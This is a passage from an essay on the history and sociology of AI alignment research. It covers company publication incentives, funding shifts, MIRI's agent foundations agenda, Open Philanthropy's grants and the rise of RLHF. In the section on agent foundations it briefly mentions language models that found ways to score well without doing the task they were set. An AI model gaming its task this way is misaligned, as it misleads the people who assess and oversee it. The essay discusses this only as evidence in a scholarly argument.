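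There may still be a way to tell this process from selection. If companies and funders merely select people who already agree with them, those people's writings should express much the same views before and after they take the job, whereas the views should shift afterwards if the job changes them. Alignment researchers' dated forum posts and comments are an unusually good record for this comparison. The comparison would have to allow for new evidence that appeared over the same period, perhaps by including people who had held similar views but turned such jobs down.

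### What companies publish

The best numbers on company incentives are in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The researchers collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They assigned each paper to one of 11 areas, then considered whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful.

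The table gives the number of papers in ten areas, with a short version of what the study found about incentives.

| Area | Papers | Incentives for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF and debate | 31 | Strong for RLHF, which makes products more helpful; weaker for debate |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect: it helps with hiring and may lead to better models |
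| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong: it prevents embarrassing failures and opens up new uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: governments increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak: some remedies would make products less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Strong for reliable answers; weak for the more theoretical work |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Weak: a long-term bet |
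| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Moderate: it may help with privacy law |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Weak: findings could invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful, but hard to say who is to blame for a failure |

The eleventh area, controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, also had no papers.

Companies seem to publish more where they have more to gain. Human feedback, robustness and evaluations account for 50 of the 80 papers. Interpretability is an exception, with the second-highest count but only indirect commercial benefits. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the values and history of one company, Anthropic, may explain this. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers. (They write "12 out of the 17", although their own count for the area is 19.) Without Anthropic's papers, interpretability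 would have had fewer than robustness. Honest AI is a smaller exception in the other direction, with only three papers despite good commercial reasons to work on it.

The pattern is weaker evidence for an external explanation than it looks. RLHF works, which makes products more useful but is also a good scientific reason to study it. The study also has no comparison group. If university researchers published the same mix of papers over the same years, company incentives would explain very little of it. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, and they didn't score the incentives, so a reader can't test how closely the incentives match the paper counts.

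Counting papers also misses research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues think this affects robustness most, because a published defence can help attackers. Their count of zero papers on interacting systems also leaves out some public work. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a test of how AI systems cooperate, but it did not meet the criteria for inclusion.

The study also made a forecast, which tests an explanation by incentives better than the counts do. It named model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design as areas where companies had published little and would probably not gain much more reason to publish. It did not name control, although it had counted no papers on it. A later post by Anthropic's alignment team, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, has control as one of its main headings. This fits the forecast, but the post doesn't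 show how much companies have published on control. A fair test would repeat the count in every area for the years since July 2024.

Anthropic's post also shows how a company can influence research it doesn't pay for. The team asks which research AI developers "will find useful" for making their future systems safe, and it lists directions it would like others to pursue because it lacks the capacity. Outsiders who follow the advice may be responding to good information, since developers know a lot about their own systems, or they may be hoping for a job, and either motive would produce the same papers.

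### What counts of people and money can show

Arb Research's 2025 estimates put far more people on iterative alignment, the largest category and the one most useful to companies, than on sparse coding or weak-to-strong generalization. This is consistent with an external explanation, but a count for one year can't show whether funding attracted researchers or followed them and their results. Nearly every funder supported sparse coding, so knowing who paid for it doesn't help explain why it grew faster than its rivals.

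To learn more, a historian would need the same figures for every year, broken down by agenda, employer and funder. Money would be a more plausible cause if spending on an agenda usually rose before its results appeared, and the results would be a more plausible cause if spending usually rose afterwards. Even this would not be conclusive, because funders may pay for an agenda when they can see, before anyone publishes, that it is about to succeed.

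Funding is also hard to measure when company staff do the research. Foundations publish the size of their grants to outside groups, but companies don't separately report what they spend on salaries and computing time for an interpretability team. A historian who counts only published grants will therefore overestimate the share of alignment research that foundations pay for.

### A community that produces its own researchers

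Counts cannot show how people come to choose an agenda. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied this through four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism and in threats to human survival have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, building the community and producing the knowledge sustain each other.

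The paper opens with an imagined student who wants to do something about the ethics of AI. The student joins a university club, reads the books and forums its members recommend, and uses them to choose a career. The student later builds language models at a company and still reads the community's research in the evenings. At every step, the student gets arguments, friends and job advice from the same people.

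This is a plausible account of how someone comes to trust one set of arguments over another, and it fits Bloor's symmetry principle because it would apply equally whether the community was right or wrong. But it can't show by itself that the community's habits led it to mistaken views, since physics has student societies, summer schools and prizes too. To show that, one would have to compare the community with a similar group that had different habits, or find views that its members kept after the evidence turned against them. The study deliberately leaves out neighbouring groups, such as researchers on the present-day harms of AI. It also treats AI safety as one community, so it can't explain why one alignment agenda gained on another within it.

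Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related but more even-handed point that researchers worried about AI, by building their own intellectual world, got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a journal issue whose editors went much further. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they wrote that a "small cohort of industrialists" seems to use its money, power and ideology to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. That would be a very large external influence, and interviews might help show how it works. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk at which Ahmed would present the first findings of an interview study. But as Kulveit's argument implies, interviews are better at showing what people believe than what caused them to believe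 it.

### The loss of FTX's money

The best way to learn how money affects a research field is to find a case where it appeared or vanished for reasons unrelated to the research. Alignment had such a case in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruism and related causes through the Future Fund, which was connected with his exchange, FTX. Ahmed and colleagues write that many of the fund's grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt for reasons that had nothing to do with the results of alignment research, and the fund dissolved.

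Ahmed and colleagues observed that the community was "still going strong" after the bankruptcy. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and interest in AI safety then rose sharply, which may have hidden the damage from the loss of money. *From Paperclips to Bombs* compares 884 LessWrong posts from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it to see how the discussion of AI risk changed. This kind of comparison can reveal a change, but it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events at about the same time, including the bankruptcy.

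A historian could get round this by comparing two groups over the same period. Suppose projects that depended on the Future Fund published 20 papers in the year before the collapse and 15 in the year after. Similar projects with other funders went from 20 to 30, because ChatGPT had made the subject popular. The first group seems to have lost only 5 papers. But if it would otherwise have grown as the second group did, it would have published 30, so the collapse cost it 15. Economists call this method "difference in differences":

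effect = (15 − 20) − (30 − 20) = −15

The calculation depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown equally. That might be false if, for instance, the Future Fund had preferred young and risky projects. Other donors may also have funded some of the projects that lost Future Fund money, probably choosing those they thought most promising. The loss of money would then look less harmful than it was, and the surviving projects would look better than average. The scandal may also have put people off effective altruism altogether, regardless of who funded their work.

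For alignment, the most interesting outcome would be what the researchers did next. Those who lost their grants may have continued with the same agenda on less money, moved to an agenda that other funders liked, or left the field. If many switched agendas, money had a strong influence on what people worked on. It would be more striking if other researchers began to think less of the agendas that had lost money, although no research results had changed. This would be a fairly clear external influence on belief, because the failure of a cryptocurrency exchange is not evidence about alignment.

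### When a leading scientist dies

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used another kind of accident, the early deaths of leading researchers, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared areas of the life sciences that had lost a leader with similar areas whose leaders had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area. People who had never worked with the scientist published more, drew on different earlier research, and produced a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

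A scientist's early death makes a good test because it usually has nothing to do with whether their ideas were right. If outsiders enter the area right after the death and their papers are good, something other than the quality of their ideas probably kept them out before. The timing, so often just after a death, would not be explained by the reply a Lakatosian might give, that the outsiders were late to notice a promising programme.

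A similar study of alignment could show whether prominent researchers hold back rival approaches, or whether their agendas depend on them for money and recruits as much as for ideas. But the method needs many deaths, and alignment is a young field with few leaders. Resignations and closures, such as the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, are more common but much less random. People often leave an agenda because they can see that it is failing or that their employer has lost interest. If the agenda then declines, those same troubles may have caused both the departure and the decline.

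## Why agent foundations rose and declined

Agent foundations is a good case for testing rival explanations because MIRI and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, both published their reasons at the time. Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI grew almost ninefold between 2016 and 2020, while agent foundations was losing ground, yet some of the agenda's supporters blame Open Philanthropy for the decline.

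### What MIRI did, 2013 to 2024

MIRI began in 2000 under another name. It wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. MIRI said in a January 2024 strategy update that its focus on agent foundations began in 2013. It was still small in 2015, when it spent $1.65 million, but hardly anyone else worked on alignment full-time. Theorists who cared about alignment had few other places to go, which alone explains much of the agenda's early prominence.

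In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions, while continuing its work on agent foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the new work only in outline. Researchers were writing software to test their intuitions, and they hoped to find a way to build capable AI without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. The update also announced that most results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep them private unless it decided otherwise.

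In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, the executive director and co-author of the 2014 agenda, wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI was still working on agent foundations, although some readers took his statement as a verdict on that research. The same update lists two new pieces of theory: Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners who may not have thought of the true explanation.

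How much this distinction matters depends on where one research programme ends and another begins. In 2018 MIRI told readers that if its earlier mathematics did not excite them, its 2017 research directions probably wouldn't either, since both were meant to clear up basic confusions about intelligence. If the 2017 directions kept the hard core of agent foundations and changed only the protective belt, their failure counts against agent foundations too.

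In its January 2024 update, MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022 but had not tried to expand it. Few people work on agent foundations today. One is Richard Ngo, who took it up around 2024 and published a retrospective on the field in August 2026.

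An explanation of the decline has to cover why MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017, why the rest of the field outgrew the agenda, and why MIRI put policy before research in 2023.

### The case that the agenda lost on its merits

Deep learning produced capable AI without a theory of what an agent is. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and deep learning has advanced much further than most people expected at the time. Even Ngo, who defends the agenda, accepts that we are now much closer to general AI without having learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

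But MIRI had never said that capable AI required a theory. The 2018 update points out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding what it was doing, and that AI developers might do the same. MIRI thought the danger was that developers would then not know what their system was aiming at. The success of deep learning therefore left the hard core untouched and mainly changed how much time there seemed to be. Soares gave this as part of the reason for dropping the 2017 work, arguing that alignment research has a deadline and researchers should therefore abandon anything that moves too slowly. This is a good reason if the standard is expected impact, but it carries no weight under Lakatos's standards.

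Critics also say that the problems MIRI solved drifted away from the one it started with. The agenda, as quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, called for theory that would make aligned systems easier to design. Four of the five results MIRI chose to show Open Philanthropy in 2016 concerned logical uncertainty. For example, a person might reasonably give a 10% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, although a computer could work it out. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. One of the four results, logical induction, shows how a reasoner could in principle assign sensible probabilities to such statements.

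Informed people disagreed about whether that was a step towards aligned AI or a detour, and Lakatos's standard for non-empirical work leaves such questions to informed judgement. MIRI conceded that nobody in machine learning was using logical induction, but said the point was to become less confused. One early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on Ngo's retrospective, saw little connection between the work and the AI systems now being built, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". On the other side, Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how an AI system could trust successors that reason much as it does. He said a paper would come soon, or at least eventually.

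This account explains the turn to policy fairly well. MIRI said in its 2024 update that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that it had less hope of a technical solution in time. The account explains MIRI's new directions in 2017 less well, because ChatGPT was five years away and MIRI had just produced the result it was proudest of. The speed of progress in machine learning already worried some of its researchers, but MIRI's main stated reason for the new directions was that good engineers could contribute to them, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

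### The case for patience

Defenders of agent foundations reply that hardly anyone has tried to build a theory of agency. In 2016, Soares hoped for a budget of $3–4 million a year, which would have paid for nine core researchers. Ngo adds that the best theories look impossible until somebody finds them. Before Newton, it would have seemed absurd that a law as short as F = ma could describe so much of the physical world, and Ngo thinks the same was true of biology before Darwin and of mathematical reasoning before Turing. People who find intelligence messy can't easily tell whether it really is messy or they lack the right theory.

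This argument is a fair warning against dismissing agent foundations, but Newton, Darwin and Turing worked in fields where people did find a theory. Ngo concedes that other fields have stayed complicated. The argument could also be used to defend any speculative theory against criticism, so it gives no reason to prefer agent foundations to another neglected idea.

A commenter on the retrospective suggested that theory sometimes has to wait for engineering, since people built steam engines more than a century before thermodynamics existed. Another replied that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. If the first commenter is even partly right, agent foundations may have been premature rather than mistaken, and theorists who can now study working AI agents should do better than those of 2014.

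A LessWrong reply to Ngo's retrospective, *What just happened?*, applies a similar idea to recruitment. It argues that a new way of thinking seldom displaces an old one until an experiment can tell them apart, as the Michelson–Morley experiment did for theories of space and time. Early alignment theorists had arguments but no experiments. The reply cites recent language models as the missing evidence, since some have found ways to score well without doing the task they were set. Such results support the early warnings about AI systems' goals, but give much less support to the mathematics of agency, which the experiments did not require.

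### What Open Philanthropy paid, and why

Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI at length before first giving it a grant. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, assessed MIRI's recent papers. One staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper was a clear exception. Judging by the advisers' discussion, the reviewed work as a whole was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

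MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about MIRI's progress. The advisers may also have favoured their own approaches, since Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei went on to help develop RLHF and Christopher Olah became a leading figure in interpretability. But Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI, and the outside academics had no stake in those approaches.

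After the review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Later grants were much larger.

| Date | Grant | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong reservations about the research, but also doubts about that judgement, and credit for MIRI's early work on the problem |
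| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |

These grants total $14.6 million. Spread evenly over their terms, they come to $0.5 million a year at first, $1.25 million from late 2017 and about $2.6 million in 2019, when two grants overlapped. For 2020 and 2021, MIRI (2020) put the figure at $4.38 million a year, including money still due from the 2019 grant. That was roughly 60% of its expected budget. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic.

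Open Philanthropy had mixed reasons for its funding decisions on MIRI. The 2016 decision responded to evidence about the research, but Open Philanthropy also chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which is a concern about appearances. The 2017 increase depended largely on one person. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical but now thought it more plausible that the work would turn out to be extremely valuable. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and again in 2020, it reported no new assessment of the research and left the amount to the committee's combined judgement, so support rose fastest when the published case for it had hardly changed.

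Funding for MIRI did not necessarily go to agent foundations. MIRI (2016) announced the first grant as support for both agent foundations and a newer machine learning agenda, and the later grants were for general support. MIRI wrote in 2018 that its improved finances let it pursue new directions in addition to the old one. The extra money may therefore have weakened agent foundations by letting MIRI pursue other work. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, because MIRI did not publish its spending on each line of research in these updates.

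### Ngo and Dai on who was at fault

Ngo's retrospective blames Open Philanthropy for the decline. Ngo writes that Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had known MIRI's arguments since 2007 but dismissed them for years because people with impressive credentials did not endorse them. Even after Karnofsky came round, according to Ngo, most of the money went to prestigious institutions. In 2017, Ngo reports, MIRI received $3.75 million, less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding, while OpenAI received $30 million and university groups almost $10 million. Dewey argued that year that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many people to the field. Ngo saw this as deferring to people who did not yet take the problem seriously.

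The shares support part of this. MIRI was growing, but Open Philanthropy was helping other groups grow faster, which would make agent foundations a smaller part of the field even if MIRI did everything right. The claim that MIRI was short of money is harder to support. Ngo's figures stop in 2017, before the two grants that raised MIRI's support most. Open Philanthropy turned down $1.5 million a year in 2016, but 14 months later it was giving $1.25 million. The delay kept MIRI from hiring faster for about a year, and by the time the money came, MIRI had already turned to its new directions.

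Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that Ngo was too lenient towards MIRI. Dai wrote that for about as long as Karnofsky had been wrong about AI, MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given more in 2016, it would have funded an attempt to do this. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited a statement from around 2013, the absence of a clear retraction until much later, and a former employee's report that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Dai also acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system.

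The 2016 grant page offers little support for Dai's claim about the money. Soares told Open Philanthropy that MIRI would spend a larger budget on researchers and supporting staff, and would put any money beyond that into prizes for open technical questions. Those researchers might still have served the plan Dai describes, so this doesn't settle what MIRI ultimately intended. Ngo's other answer was that a team that got stuck on the plan's first step, solving agent foundations, would at least have done little damage.

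Dai is more persuasive on the general point that MIRI's own choices matter. MIRI itself moved its main effort in 2017 and decided to keep the results private, and Ngo's criticism of the funder cannot explain either decision. But Dai's account explains little about why researchers elsewhere didn't take up the agenda, since they could have rejected a poor plan for using the theory and still worked on the theory.

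### Yudkowsky's challenge to Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT had followed two mistaken views, that general AI was probably 30 or more years away and that the chance of it ruining humanity was below 10%. He cited reports by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith as examples. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like these would govern MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked anyone who knew better to prove him wrong by showing that people with other views had controlled substantial funds, not just that staff had been free to disagree.

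One respondent with some inside knowledge agreed that both figures were a fair summary of the organization's views around 2020, but thought they had little effect on grants for technical research because staff preferred to plan for early and dangerous AI anyway, where they had more chance of influencing the outcome. Another pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within 20 years at at least 10% and called this an important reason to prioritize it. A third remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took seriously the forecasts that such AI would arrive soon, but asked the audience to keep this confidential for fear of drawing others into building AI.

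Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, wrote that he had spent a lot of time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He conceded that his forecasts might count as bad, since he now thinks transformative AI will more likely than not arrive by about 2031. But he denied that poor forecasts make for poor decisions, and thought that following the people who expected transformative AI soonest would often have led to worse decisions. These answers come mostly from people defending their own past work or their colleagues', although the 2016 post has a date on it and anyone can check it.

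The charge seems to get the effect on agent foundations backwards. The advisers of 2016 thought the agenda would be least useful if deep learning succeeded soon. If Open Philanthropy had expected AI sooner, it would have had more reason to avoid slow theoretical work. Soares reasoned the same way in 2020. A higher estimate of the danger might have helped MIRI, whose researchers thought ordinary methods would fail. But MIRI's largest grant came in February 2020, when, by Yudkowsky's account, the unfavourable views prevailed.

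One commenter offered another explanation, based on a rumour. Academics had supposedly told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI were cranks, and the staff feared for their own credibility. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant page gives this some support. There, Open Philanthropy discussed what the size of the grant would signal and complained that MIRI's manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. This concern could well have made the first grant smaller. By 2017, Open Philanthropy said it was less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI.

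### Secrecy, hiring and lost hope

MIRI was secretive partly because its researchers could not predict whether a better understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems. A discovery could be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations safer but no faster, or like probability theory, which later became central to machine learning. MIRI also found that researchers censored themselves when they expected to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, and MIRI expected privacy to speed up its work overall.

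MIRI also expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and fundraising would be harder, and outsiders would give less feedback. The worry about fundraising was largely mistaken, because grants kept rising and MIRI said in its 2019 fundraising appeal that donors had helped it double its research team in two years. MIRI had adopted the policy partly because money was no longer so tight. But the lack of outside criticism makes it hard to learn from what followed. In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the new work to fail soon. When it did, Soares could not say whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor, and outsiders had nothing to examine.

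Secrecy explains why the 2017 directions left so little for other people to build on, but it explains less about agent foundations, because MIRI kept publishing some of that work. Agent foundations was also hard to expand because few people could do it. Until 2018 MIRI needed new researchers to share its taste in problems extremely closely, so even a generous funder could not have expanded the agenda quickly. A company that wanted people to train and test models could hire from a much larger pool.

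Company jobs may have drawn some theorists away, but MIRI's documents offer little evidence of it. In 2020 MIRI said that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from the research that suited them. Evan Hubinger spent much of that year at MIRI comparing proposals for making ordinary machine learning safe and working on debate, so he, at least, had changed subject before he joined Anthropic. Salaries might matter more for people who never applied to MIRI, but its records don't cover them.

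The founders' beliefs mattered a great deal. The 2017 project "largely failed" in the sense that two people had lost hope in it, while others at MIRI wanted to rescue it. By late 2021 Yudkowsky was calling the situation "incredibly grim". By 2024 he and Soares thought that humanity should find ways to make people more intelligent before attempting technical alignment. Their pessimism was partly a response to evidence, including slow results at MIRI and rapid progress elsewhere. MIRI also gave a more hopeful reason for turning to policy, which was that the public and politicians had listened to its warnings in 2023 more readily than it expected.

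In a note to MIRI's 2024 update, a colleague named Lisa objected to putting policy first. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards. She had seen the same setbacks and new AI models as the leadership, so these alone cannot explain the decision.

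## Why human feedback outgrew the plans it was meant to serve

While agent foundations was declining, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a standard part of training chatbots. Its developers at OpenAI had thought of it as a first step. Paul Christiano, who started the work there, wanted to move on to scalable oversight, which received much less work. The two outcomes may have different causes. RLHF may have spread because it worked, while its intended successors stalled for lack of money. Or companies may have spread RLHF for profit, while the successors stalled because they were bad ideas.

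By about 2018 there were three proposals for the next step:

- In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. Trainers teach the model to imitate the combined answers, then repeat the process with the improved model.
- In debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, training rewards whichever of two opposing AI systems persuades a human judge.
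- In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike, people use RLHF to train assistants that help them evaluate the work of other AI systems. With this help they can train a more capable system, which then helps them evaluate the next one.

All of these plans required training models on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect, so it made sense to test first whether such training could work at all.

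### From Atari games to ChatGPT

According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on such judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered a version in which a program replaced the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The method worked on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano also tried it on a language model that year, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to have an early version of amplification by about the end of 2018, but the first RLHF project on language models, by a team under Irving, took until 2019.

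Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. The team's next project, on summarizing text, went well enough that some members began applying the method to OpenAI's products. This led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then applied RLHF.

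OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's second retrospective on the field, ChatGPT drew on InstructGPT and WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI, had argued that WebGPT was an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined it. Someone on the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and many billions of dollars of investment followed. A technique that alignment researchers had developed was now part of the best-known AI product in the world.

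### Evidence that the approach worked

Christiano expected people to build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and he expected progress to be gradual. Ngo, who is critical of much of what Christiano did, agrees that he has been right on both points. These expectations were a good reason to study neural networks instead of waiting for a theory, but a weaker reason to prefer RLHF to theoretical work. As Ngo points out, people might build an AI system without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it.

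RLHF also had results of its own. In InstructGPT's main test, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT was not significantly better on tests of bias. By Lakatos's standard this looks like progress, because Christiano had bet that training on costly human judgements would be practical when most researchers he asked thought it would not be.

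The comparison somewhat favored InstructGPT, since OpenAI had trained it on the preferences of the people who were now rating it. Ngo conceded in a comment under the retrospective that allowing for this might bring the hundredfold difference in size "a long way down". In a preliminary experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So the model had not just learned the tastes of the raters who trained it, but it may still have learned to produce answers that raters in general like, including wrong answers that sound right.

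Most of the test questions came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues argued that the usual academic tests did not reflect what people used language models for. In one of their samples, about 46% of requests asked the model to write something, while a much smaller share involved classification and question answering, which academic tests favour. A high score therefore gave people at OpenAI a commercial reason to be impressed, because customers would probably like the product, and a scientific one, because the model was doing what people asked, which was how the team defined alignment.

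Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made a more general case for this kind of work in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote that if researchers can address a problem directly, they need "a good excuse for not doing so". They argued that alignment researchers had such an excuse when there were no capable general-purpose AI systems to study, but that large language models had removed it. Researchers could now try several methods on the same system and see which was simplest, and persistent failure would show them where the hard problems were. On this argument, better models gave people an internal reason to take up RLHF and similar methods, although companies had built the models and decided who could use them.

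### The case that alignment work became product work

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, tells the story differently. In Ngo's account, Christiano, Irving and Leike justified RLHF by the proposals that were supposed to follow it, but the engineering soon had little to do with those proposals. Ngo sees very little difference between that engineering and what someone with foresight who simply wanted more capable AI would have done.

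Researchers at OpenAI wanted stronger language models partly to study human feedback. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. Irving recalled that his group had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

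DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to language models until Irving arrived. He helped start its first large one, Gopher, in 2020 and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He also said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo argues that Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were inventing a general assistant so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

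This is good evidence that the same people and projects served both purposes, but it does not show that commercial motives came first. In 2017 Christiano's team did not pursue the language-model version when its prototype did poorly, and Hassabis changed his mind when he saw Sparrow work. Results influenced both decisions. Even Yudkowsky, who thought Christiano's larger plans would fail, praised the summarization project because the team had measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. Yudkowsky had no commercial stake in the project, and when a commenter brought this up, Ngo moved somewhat towards the view that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

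Ngo has better evidence of external influence on individual careers. Ngo admits joining OpenAI largely for prestige and closeness to power, and thinks earlier recruits cared less about prestige but reasoned under similar pressures. Ngo also notes that some alignment researchers defended work on language models as a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, yet researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to language models. Ngo takes this inconsistency as a sign that the safety argument was not sincere. But the researchers may have seen little danger in adding a limited amount of reinforcement learning to a model that had mostly learned from text, or different people may have held the two views.

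### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers can seldom make progress on hard problems before they have implemented the simple solutions. Until someone has built RLHF, it is hard to study the ways it might fail or to interest anyone in them. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, made a similar point in reply to Ngo. If researchers had tried debate before RLHF and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the arguing had helped or the human ratings alone had produced the result.

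Christiano also thought his work had done little to speed up AI. He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it. He later added a note guessing that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back might make matters worse, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. Ngo objects that alignment researchers have used this argument to defend faster progress in almost everything AI depends on, each time assuming something else would slow AI down later. Any justification by expected impact can be abused in this way. Christiano's version is hard to test because it compares what happened with a later, faster rush that never took place.

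### Would companies have built it anyway?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. That success, in his view, had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano answered that OpenAI had improved the underlying model a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that most people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

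Ngo rejects that last claim by citing the result in which raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to a much larger one, and mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. It was plain GPT-3, which nobody had trained to follow instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether imitation would have done as well.

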